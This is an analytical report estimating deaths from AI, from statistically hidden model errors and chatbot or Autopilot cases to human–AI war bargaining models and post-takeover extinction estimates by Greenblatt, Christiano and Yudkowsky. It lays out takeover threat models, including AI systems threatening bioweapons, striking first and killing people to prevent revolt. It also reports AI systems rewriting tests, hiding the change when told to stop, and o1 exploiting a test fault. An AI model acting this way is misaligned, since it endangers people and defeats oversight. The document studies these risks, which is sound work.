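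Whether anyone notices the deaths depends mainly on how many people would have died anyway. Researchers could compare people whose care involved the model with similar people whose care did not. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the risk of death without the model and *p*₁ is the risk with it. The 7.85 comes from two common standards, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. The table assumes that *p*₀ is 1 in 1,000.

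| Added risk of death | People needed in each group | Deaths the model causes in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 million | 165 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 158 million | 1,600 |

So a smaller error can kill more people before a study detects it. In the last row, the study would need more people than ever used the model. If researchers compared all 100 million uses with 100 million similar cases, they would have only about a 61% chance of detecting the 1,000 deaths. They would also have to be sure that the two groups were otherwise alike, because a slight difference in age could hide or mimic the model's 1% increase in the death rate.

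The study could be much smaller if such deaths were normally rare. If only 1 in 100,000 people would have died without the model, 2.4 million people in each group would be enough. And if the model caused a kind of death that nothing else causes, there would be a 95% chance of at least one such death in the first 300,000 uses.

The painkiller Vioxx carried a hidden risk that caused an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States between 1999 and 2004, according to researchers led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration. The trial that led its maker to withdraw it could detect the danger with only about 2,600 participants because the drug caused roughly one extra heart attack, stroke or similar event a year for every 140 people who took it. A trial of that size would be too small to detect an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is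 about 700 times smaller.

### Deaths recorded so far

No official body publishes a worldwide total of deaths caused by AI. Tuovinen's *Death by AI* searched three public databases for fatal or near-fatal incidents. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches Tesla's reports to American regulators with news of local crashes. Testimony to the Oregon Legislature gives a wider count for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) counts lawsuits over chatbots. These totals overlap, so adding them would count some cases more than once.

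| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tuovinen | Fatal accidents involving self-driving or partly self-driving vehicles in three databases | Well over 30 accidents |
| Oregon testimony, October 2025 | Deaths that people have linked to Autopilot | 65 reported, 54 later verified by investigators or expert witnesses |
| Electrek, October 2026 | Fatal Tesla crashes that the press had reported as ordinary ones, although driver assistance was on | 9 deaths |
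| Psychiatric Times, end of 2025 | Known lawsuits against the makers of ChatGPT and Character.AI | At least 10 lawsuits, involving 7 suicides |

The vehicle counts mostly show that a system was in use, not that it caused a death. American carmakers must report a fatal crash if driver assistance was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, according to the road-safety regulator NHTSA. In two of Electrek's nine cases, a Tesla had stopped on a motorway and another vehicle hit it from behind. The software may have stopped the cars, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. Tuovinen found many cases in which it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

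The same data can also miss deaths. NHTSA says that a manufacturer may not know of a crash unless the car's owner contacts it, and Senator Markey's office notes that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Electrek found that Tesla had removed the description of events from 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information. The figures also don't show whether the software is more dangerous than a human driver, because NHTSA does not adjust them for the number of cars or the miles driven.

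There seems to be no comparable count for medical software. Tuovinen lists incidents involving a system that ranked patients for liver transplants and another that set staff levels in a care home, but warns that AI's role in some of these cases is unclear.

Causation is hardest to establish for chatbots, because even when chat logs contain terrible advice, we can't tell from them what the person would have done without it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, say ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach". OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors long before he used it, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication before she died. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors,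 who is responsible when things go wrong?* discusses her case and cites a study in which AI models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did, but adds that such research doesn't prove what caused her death.

We can also learn very little about the total effect by counting lawsuits. Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT’s Dark Side Encouraged Wave of Suicides, Grieving Families Say* cites figures OpenAI published in October 2025, which show that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. If its users killed themselves at the world's average rate, about 70,000 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A chatbot that raised or lowered that number by 1% would cause or prevent about 700 deaths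 a year. We can't tell from the lawsuits whether the effect is closer to an increase or a decrease, because people who lived because of a chatbot's advice have no reason to sue.

### Is there a natural ceiling?

An accident at one AI-run factory or dam probably could not kill tens of millions of people, because it can kill only those whom the site's fuel, poison or water can reach. The deadliest aviation accident, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. The Banqiao dam in China failed in 1975, and estimates of the death toll, including later famine and disease, range from 26,000 to more than 200,000.

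That limit does not apply when the harm can spread. A virus that escaped from an AI-run laboratory could infect people anywhere, and a false alarm in a nuclear warning system could start a war. A blackout caused by faulty control software would kill people in the same ways as one caused by attackers.

Deaths from scattered errors aren't confined to one area. At an added risk of 1 in 100,000, it would take 100 billion uses to cause a million deaths, and only some uses of AI affect whether someone lives. The toll also stops growing if someone discovers the error and corrects it, which tends to happen sooner when the risk is large. But discovering a danger doesn't guarantee that people will end it. Scientists established in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, and tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year.

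### Can regulators learn as they did in aviation?

Flying has become far safer partly because investigators study near misses as well as crashes. In aviation, an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. According to the AI Incident Database, which applies this idea to AI, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Regulation explains only part of this fall, because engines and navigation also improved. The death rate halved about every eight years over that half century. AI developers release new models every few months, so the lessons of one accident may be out of date before regulators can apply them.

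The chemical industry changed after Bhopal too. A 1986 American law requires companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they hold, and a 1992 rule requires plants to analyse how their processes could fail. The number of deaths these measures have prevented is less clear, because another accident like Bhopal was unlikely in any one year even without them.

AI has no equivalent of aviation's reporting system. The AI Incident Database depends on voluntary submissions, so a rise in reports may only reflect more press attention. MIT uses a language model to sort the submissions, and TIME reports that researchers are adapting methods from disease surveillance to interpret the data. These methods may help with deaths already linked to AI. Scattered deaths, with no accident site to draw attention, may never enter a database, so regulators would have to look for them in ordinary death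 records.

Developers could make that search easier by releasing updates gradually. Suppose a company gives an updated model to half of its hospital customers, chosen at random, and compares death rates before giving it to the rest. With 1.6 million patients in each half and a normal death rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting an added risk of 1 in 10,000. It would almost certainly miss an added risk of 1 in 100,000.

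## How many could die in a conflict between humans and AI systems?

AI systems that escaped their operators' control might be too weak to defeat humanity but too strong for anyone to switch off quickly. The resulting conflict could last for months or years and might end in a failed or partial takeover. Nothing like this has happened, and there are very few estimates of how many people it would kill. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested around a billion deaths, with low confidence.

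### How a takeover attempt could unfold

Paul Christiano, who puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, described how one might happen in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. According to Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, AI systems could have advantages over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Christiano also thinks that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

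Christiano doesn't expect humans to be united against AI systems. An AI system could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Christiano, quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether the trouble came from the AI, the government or a technology company. Some might therefore resist the shutdown, and the fighting could be partly between humans.

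He thinks many people could also die soon after a takeover if humans could no longer keep their environment habitable. If a takeover attempt failed, the defence against it could also kill some people. If stopping the AI systems meant cutting off electricity to 300 million people for a month, and deaths rose as they did in New York's 2003 blackout, about 65,000 more people would die. At the much higher rate in Jeremie Harris's blackout scenario, about 6.5 million would die.

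The closest real event so far is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which caused no reported deaths. Christiano said that this and similar incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. The incident is good evidence that agents can break into computer systems they shouldn't, but much weaker evidence about how many people they might kill. The agents neither saw humans as obstacles nor aimed to take over completely, which are the motives that would give an AI system a reason to attack people.

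A partial takeover might begin with a threat. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that AI systems could deter humans by threatening mass death from biological weapons and offer technology to countries that cooperated. Such a standoff might last for decades without killing anyone, as nuclear deterrence between the great powers has, but it would leave people permanently at risk from a miscalculation.

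Sceptics doubt that AI systems could get this far. A professor writing in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* in September 2026 argues that intelligence is not the same as power, since even a superintelligent AI that wanted to cover the planet in factories would face planning rules, lawsuits and protesters. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismissed the doomsday scenarios as "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). The same article cites RAND's finding that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. These are good reasons to expect an early takeover attempt to fail, but an AI system could still kill many people before it lost.

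### The bargaining model of war

Enemies usually have a reason to avoid war, because it destroys some of what they are fighting over. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this idea to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. His analysis doesn't apply to vastly stronger systems, which would have almost no need to bargain with us.

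AI systems could fight humans without having a government of their own. Goldstein thinks the conflict might be a civil war or a guerrilla campaign, and that a state with weak political institutions would be especially vulnerable. If the AI systems won, they could form a state and later fight other countries. He imagines the process beginning with AI workers going on strike and then pooling money for their own protection.

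In the bargaining model, which Goldstein takes from the political scientist James Fearon, two sides want shares of the same resources. Suppose the AI side has a probability *p* of winning a war, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. The expected values of war are:

AI side: *p*(1 − *d*)

Human side: (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

These add up to 1 − *d*, so if both sides agree on *p*, they will always both prefer some peaceful division to war. In Goldstein's example, each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original total to each side. Any deal that gives the AI side between 40% and 60%, and humans the rest, is at least as good as war for both. In general, the AI side's share can run from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1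 − *d*), which in this example equals the lower limit.

The sides may fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. The table extends Goldstein's example to some other beliefs.

| What the two sides believe | Least the AI side will accept | Least humans will accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance, and war destroys 20% | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| Each thinks its own chance is 70%, and war destroys 20% | 56% | 56% | No, they want 112% in total |
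| Humans are certain they will win, the AI side thinks the odds are even, and war destroys 20% | 40% | 80% | No, they want 120% in total |
| Each is certain it will win, but war destroys 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes, an equal split |

Goldstein gives several reasons why humans and AI systems might disagree this badly. Nobody can tell from test scores who would win a war, and there would be no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and nobody fully understands how they make decisions. Each side might also bluff. Goldstein argues that even if the outcome were equally hard for both sides to predict, they might still disagree because they might analyse the same evidence differently. Humans might be overconfident, because many people assume that AI will always be obedient.

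The last row of the table shows that even extreme overconfidence doesn't rule out a deal if both sides expect a war to be destructive enough. But the prospect of destruction protects people only if the AI side cares about what the war destroys. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and war would cost humans 20% of the value of the resources but the AI side only 5%, because it places no value on human lives. A deal is still possible, but the AI side will demand at least 47.5% of the resources, instead of the 40% it would accept if war also cost it 20%. If war does break out, the AI side will have no reason to stop because of the number of people dying.

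### Promises that nobody can enforce

War can also happen when both sides know who would win. AI systems may be getting stronger, so humans can't rely on a deal that those systems will later be strong enough to break.

Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 100 units this year and another 100 next year. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance next year. A war this year would destroy 20% of both years' resources and give the rest to the winner, so humans could expect 144 units from fighting now. The AI side could offer them all 100 units this year, but next year it could expect 72 units from a war, so it would leave humans at most 28. Peace is therefore worth at most 128 units to humans, so they do better by attacking now.

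Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 150 of the 200 units, since the AI side expects only 16 from a war this year. But humans would have no way to enforce the deal once the balance of power had changed. If humans' chance of winning a war fell only from 90% to 70%, they could be sure of at least 56 units next year. A peace deal could then give them at least 156 units in total, which is more than they would expect from war.

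A slower change in power therefore makes peace easier to keep. Goldstein fears that AI's abilities could jump suddenly, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves. He compares the situation to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous. The AI side might expect humans to attack for the same reason and strike first.

Goldstein expects disputes over off-switches and AI self-improvement to be particularly hard to settle, because a compromise on either would change the balance of power. Humans would become stronger if AI systems accepted an off-switch, and AI systems would become stronger if humans let them improve themselves.

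History only partly supports this argument. The United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power without a war between them, so a change in power doesn't make fighting inevitable. But Britain could expect to survive as an independent country under American leadership, and humans might have no such confidence about AI.

A reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war*, Goldstein's online introduction to his paper, objects that an AI catastrophe may be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. If so, the bargaining model would be irrelevant to the worst cases. The model still seems useful for a period when AI systems are dangerous but can't be sure of winning, which is when most failed and partial takeovers would occur.

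### Why the fighting could be hard to limit

Human enemies often restrain themselves because each has something similar to lose. For example, an army may spare enemy cities to protect its own. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling in calling the obvious stopping places in a war "focal points", such as coastlines, borders and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. The first number in each cell is humans' payoff and the second is the AI side's.

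| | AI side chooses total war | AI side chooses limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans choose total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans choose limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both choose limited war, but each will do so only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. AI systems might have no civilians or cities, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Biological weapons would be especially one-sided, because they kill people but don't damage computers. Humans could also kill their own civilians by attacking data centres, which may be inside human cities.

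Goldstein suggests that governments could create similarities on purpose by giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each city to a computer cluster that humans would destroy in retaliation. Such a list would deter an AI system only if it valued those particular computers and could not move its operations elsewhere. The list would be much less effective against software with copies in many countries.

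### Could legal rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, by default, humans and capable AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by trying to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither tried. To make peace more valuable, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

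They aim to protect people, not to improve the welfare of AI systems. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict. Contracts would let each side make many small, profitable trades that it would lose by going to war. They point out in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that the law already gives such rights to corporations and states, which are also powerful and not human.

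Suppose trade with humans is worth one unit a year to an AI system, and each year there is a 95% chance that trade will continue for another year. The expected total is 20 units. If an attack is worth 15 units after allowing for losses and the risk of defeat, the AI system does better by keeping the peace. But if it expects to replace all its human trading partners after three years, trade is worth only about 2.9 units and the attack is worth more.

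Goldstein's own point about shifts in power is therefore a serious objection to the proposal. An AI system could trade peacefully while it was weak, then attack when it no longer needed people. In the meantime, it could use its property to buy computers or pay human supporters. It might also distrust its new rights, since a future government could repeal them.

The proposal would also do little about an AI system pursuing something humans would never sell, such as permanent control over its own training. It seems most promising when AI systems still depend on people, their abilities are growing slowly and money can help them achieve their goals. Those conditions might not last, but even delaying a conflict could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer.

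### Why weaker AI systems might kill more people

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Greenblatt, gives a reason to expect that a less powerful AI system would in some cases kill more people than a more powerful one. The less powerful system would be less confident of taking over without killing large numbers of people, so it would have more to gain from killing them.

Suppose an AI system would give up at most five percentage points of its chance of winning to avoid killing millions of people. If it were overwhelmingly strong, it might have a 98% chance of winning without mass killing and a 99% chance with it, so it would spare people. If it were weaker, its chance might be 20% without mass killing and 50% with it, so it would kill them.

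The same reasoning applies after a partial takeover. Humans would pose little threat to AI systems with complete control, but systems that controlled only some countries might kill the people there to prevent a revolt. Greenblatt also notes that failed takeover attempts before a successful one could kill many people.

This argument has limits. A system too weak to obtain deadly weapons can't kill millions, however much it might gain from doing so. A weak system also depends more on human allies and on the workers who keep power stations and data centres running. Greenblatt acknowledges that sparing people could help an AI system keep such allies. The most dangerous systems may therefore be those that can kill millions and no longer need many people's help, but still can't be sure of winning.

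### Many competing systems

Having many AI systems that nobody controls makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, for example by starting a pandemic that weakened its human and AI rivals. If each of 50 systems had an independent 2% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit would be about 64%. If all 50 were copies of one model in the same situation, that chance could be as low as 2%.

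Competition could also lead an AI system to attack now, rather than wait for a safer opportunity, if it expected a rival to seize power first. Some systems might instead protect humans because they needed them as workers or allies. Their protection could save lives in a drone war, where defenders can shoot down the attackers' machines, but a single system that released a contagious virus could cause deaths that none of the others could prevent.

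### The estimate of a billion deaths

In an online discussion in 2024, Greenblatt said there was a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die if AI took over. Another participant doubted that the toll would be close to a billion, which seemed to him "a narrow target" between higher and lower tolls. He could imagine an AI system killing everyone, or killing almost eight billion people and keeping digital copies of the rest. He could also imagine a failed attempt that killed millions, which he compared to a major industrial accident.

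After thinking further, the doubter suggested two routes to such a toll. People might use AI to commit genocide or fight a war, or a booming AI economy might do enormous environmental damage before humans brought it under control. Greenblatt added others:

- An AI system could release a biological weapon to destabilise the world and improve its own position.
- A world war could turn nuclear.
- AI systems in control of some countries could kill people they saw as a threat.
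- Several AI factions could cause environmental collapse as they raced each other, even if all of them would have preferred to keep humans alive.

He said that deaths in scenarios like these might follow a log-normal distribution centred on roughly a billion. For comparison, he estimated that a war as deadly as the Second World War, relative to world population, would now kill about 300 million people.

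A distribution centred on a billion deaths can still give most of its probability to tolls far from a billion. Greenblatt didn't say how wide the distribution was, but suppose there is a 90% chance that the toll would fall between 100 million and 10 billion, with any figure above 8.2 billion counting as the death of everyone. The chance of a toll between 500 million and two billion is then only about 38%, and the average toll is about two billion, although the median is a billion. The objection about a narrow target therefore applies to a forecast of almost exactly a billion deaths, but not to a distribution this wide.

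The more important weakness is that little evidence supports the centre of the distribution. Xia and Robock estimate that a large nuclear war could kill 360 million people immediately, but the toll would reach billions only if the disputed forecasts of famine were right. Greenblatt himself doubts that nuclear winter would kill far more people than the war. He also said he was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill a much smaller share of a country's people. That comparison would favour a lower figure, although human plotters usually need a living population to govern, and AI systems might not.

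In his later notes, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, or about two billion people, in cases where the AI systems' later industrial growth did not cause extinction. This is not independent support for the earlier figure, since both estimates are his.

Both figures assume that AI takes over, so neither estimates how many people would die in an attempt that humans defeated. The expected death toll of a failed attempt could still be large. If such an attempt killed ten million people, a yearly chance of only 0.12% would mean 12,000 expected deaths a year, as many as the extra deaths Righetti attributes to AI help with epidemics. Christiano's forecasts don't give the probability of a failed attempt, because they cover only successful takeovers.

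## If AI systems took over completely, would everyone die?

After a complete takeover, humans could no longer stop AI systems from killing them, so their survival would depend on the systems' goals. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that about half of the people then alive would die, and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. These figures apply only if a takeover happens, so they aren't forecasts of the overall chance of dying from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the most likely result of a takeover is that nobody survives.

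### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt gave his estimate in 2025 in notes for Redwood Research that he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He defines extinction as the takeover killing literally everyone within 300 years. He counts people as dead if AI systems change them into very different people without their informed consent. Uploading, or copying someone's mind onto a computer, counts as death only if the person would still object to it after reflection.

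He considers three ways in which a takeover could kill people. AI systems might kill people to win power or keep it. After winning, they might expand industry so fast that the Earth became uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for materials. Or they might want people dead or drastically altered.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
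|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | Not stated | 5% | About 25% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% | Not stated |

Industrial expansion accounts for the most deaths. Its 30% consists of 15 percentage points from extinction, about seven from cases in which a large share of people die but some survive, and about seven from cases with smaller tolls.

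He thinks AI systems are unlikely to actively want to kill people. Because people appear so often in AI training data, a system might develop a strong preference about them, such as wanting to rewire their brains so that they approve of the system. But he thinks that, after reflection, most systems would probably care about something less specific than the condition of the humans alive at the time.

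He then combines the causes:

Expected share of people killed = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

The 0.25 is the chance of extinction, and the 0.35 is the average share of people killed if there is no extinction. At today's population, half of humanity is about 4.1 billion people. Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached these two totals, but they fit his figures for the separate causes. If the causes are independent, those figures imply a 22% chance of extinction and an average toll of 34% to 37% if there is no extinction.

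### Why sparing people would be cheap

Greenblatt expects that AI systems would kill everyone if they had no motive to keep people alive, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He puts the chance of everyone dying after a complete takeover far below 100% because he thinks even a very small motive could be enough for AI systems to spare people. Here, an AI system "cares" about people if it would give up some resources to keep them alive, whether or not it feels anything.

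Sparing people would set AI systems back mainly by delaying their spread into space. The universe is expanding, so some distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach during the delay. But the systems could expand at full speed until they had enough factories to build shelters, pause while they moved people inside, and then continue. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month and very likely by less than a year, and that they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. They would give up more by leaving the Earth habitable, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

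Paul Christiano gave a similar range, a billionth to a trillionth, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would willingly spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment or treating fictional characters well.

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail to protect people. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that people are protected, which he rounds to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would lead the systems to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15% and raises the chance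 that people are protected to 72%, leaving a 28% chance that the systems' expansion kills a large share of people. He reduces that to about 25% because some AI systems may not want to expand quickly.

The 20% covers three ways in which a slight motive could fail. One is that an impatient AI system might value resources now so much more than resources later that even a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it wanted. Impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because such a system would gain less from a slow victory and have more reason to accept a deal with humans.

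Competition could greatly increase what an AI system loses by delaying. If several systems were racing to claim resources and couldn't agree to slow down, a system that paused to protect people might lose a large part of its share to the others. A few days' head start would add almost nothing to the total resources within reach, but it could determine which system gets them. Christiano considered conflict of this kind the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

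An AI system might also be irrational, or never act on such a small priority. People and organisations rarely pursue goals that matter so little to them, because even working out what to do takes more effort than the goal is worth. Greenblatt thinks AI systems in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might be better at pursuing minor goals, and considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

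A slight motive would do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people might decide whether the AI systems won.

### Is a billionth of the universe a small price?

A reader of the Redwood Research notes objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. In a slightly extended version of another reader's example, an AI system counts each human death as a loss of one unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would sacrifice up to 8.2 million stars to save 8.2 billion people, so it would spare them if it lost only the Sun by doing so. But it would not accept a delay that put a galaxy like ours, with about 100 billion stars, out of reach, even if it had a billion other galaxies.

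Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a billionth of whatever one has. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even people who judge actions mainly by their consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI system that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare us. The fact that sparing people would take few resources therefore makes survival more likely only if AI systems have the right sort of preference, and it is no reason to expect that they will.

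### Would anyone else pay?

Other civilisations might also give AI systems a motive to keep people alive. An AI system might meet aliens who would trade for living humans. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Some readers replied that these trading partners might accept stored copies of people instead, or even prefer them.

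In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would care enough by themselves at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough of a motive at about 75%, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome. If those conditions held and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. If the conditions had only a 50% chance of holding, the total would fall to 59%. He also accepts that the two motives are correlated, which would lower it further.

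By then he had raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%, and the chance of something like extinction to about 25%. If the 25% figure also refers only to industrial expansion, the rest of his method would give roughly a 32% chance of extinction and an average death toll of about 57% of people.

### The case that everyone would die

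Soares told Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, that the most likely result of building superintelligence was "literally everybody on the planet dying". He defines superintelligence as AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. His argument starts from how developers make AI. They use an automatic process that adjusts trillions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the system may pursue things nobody asked for. Users have reported, for example, that AI systems changed the tests for a programming problem instead of solving it. When told to stop, some did it again and hid the change.

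Soares argues that a superintelligence indifferent to people would have several reasons to kill them. It could use the energy in living things. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. And a humanity that had built one superintelligence might build another, a potential rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself almost completely from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. His reply is convincing for AI systems in secure control.

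In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He says that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do it. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

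People couldn't rely on trade to keep their sunlight either. Under the economic rule of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hot dogs and buns cuts the efficient country's working time from 26 hours to 25 and the other country's from 50 to 45. But the rule assumes that both countries continue to exist. Suppose the sunlight that reaches the Earth is worth 100 units a year to an AI system, and everything people could make for it is worth one. The system would gain far more by taking the light than by trading with people.

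Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI systems to limit themselves to a modest amount of energy. Companies earn more from systems that persist with hard problems, so he thinks they will keep training systems to do that. In one security test, the program that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault that let it start the program itself and read the answer. Greenblatt allows that some AI systems might not aim for rapid growth, but says that if even one of several powerful systems did, that growth would happen unless the others fought that system or agreed with it to hold back.

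Yudkowsky and Greenblatt both expect indifferent AI systems to kill everyone, and both think that keeping people alive would take very few resources. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, could power every human body. They disagree about whether AI systems would want to give up even that much.

### Would slight concern be the right kind?

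Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from slight concern in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AI systems will acquire a preference for every idea in their training data. Even if an AI system acquired a faint preference for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort it. People who love nature might still want to remove parasites that cause agony, and an AI system that liked having humans around might want to change those humans too.

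The preference could also mean many things. A system might grant every wish, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* adds that the result would also be horrible if AI valued humans as historical relics.

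This is a strong argument that slight concern would not give people good lives, but a weaker argument that they would die. People living under the values of the 2020s would survive, even if they strongly disliked those values. In other cases, the number of deaths depends on what counts as death. If AI systems edited everyone into very different people against their will, Greenblatt would call that extinction, although a body count would be zero.

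The argument also applies best to an AI system that wants the world to contain something like people, because such a system could always design something it liked better. It is weaker for a system that wants to avoid harming whoever already exists. A reader of Soares's essay suggested that AI systems might learn this kind of respect from human culture. Such respect would lead them to leave existing humans alone, though never to create humans. Nobody knows which of these preferences training is more likely to produce, or whether it will produce either.

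Soares was less certain in 2023 than the title of his later book suggests. He thought it moderately likely that an AI system would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected such a system to build an optimised imitation of them, which he would count as killing us. He also thought an AI system might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He said he hadn't thought much about such outcomes because he cared more about what happened to the rest of the universe.

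### Are intermediate death tolls unlikely?

The researcher John-Clark Levin expects superintelligence to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do.

Levin argues that industrial expansion would kill billions of people and spare the rest only if AI systems cared enough about people to take power without mass killing, but too little to prevent billions of deaths afterwards. He also argues that people would fight back if they learned that the oceans were about to boil, and would either defeat the AI systems in time or give the systems a reason to exterminate everyone. He adds that defences often hold until they collapse completely. Hospitals can keep deaths from an epidemic low until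 patients overwhelm them, and an army may protect civilians well until it is defeated.

These are good reasons to doubt that industrial expansion would kill about half of humanity. They apply less to deaths during the takeover, which contribute at least as much as industrial expansion to the intermediate death tolls in Greenblatt's estimate.

Levin also says his figures imply about 89% expected fatalities if AI takes over. This is correct only if none of the 63% involves a takeover. The table is based on the assumption that the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average, and it omits the few deaths in the 63%.

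| Outcomes that count as takeovers | Calculation | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| The 29% and the 8% | (29 + 4) ÷ 37 | 89% |
| The same, plus 10 points of the 63% | (29 + 4) ÷ 47 | 70% |
| All outcomes | (29 + 4) ÷ 100 | 33% |

His percentages seem to cover every outcome, including those in which humans stay in control, so it makes sense to leave out most of the 63%. But leaving out all of it assumes that every takeover would kill more than a few people, which is a large part of what Greenblatt and his critics disagree about.

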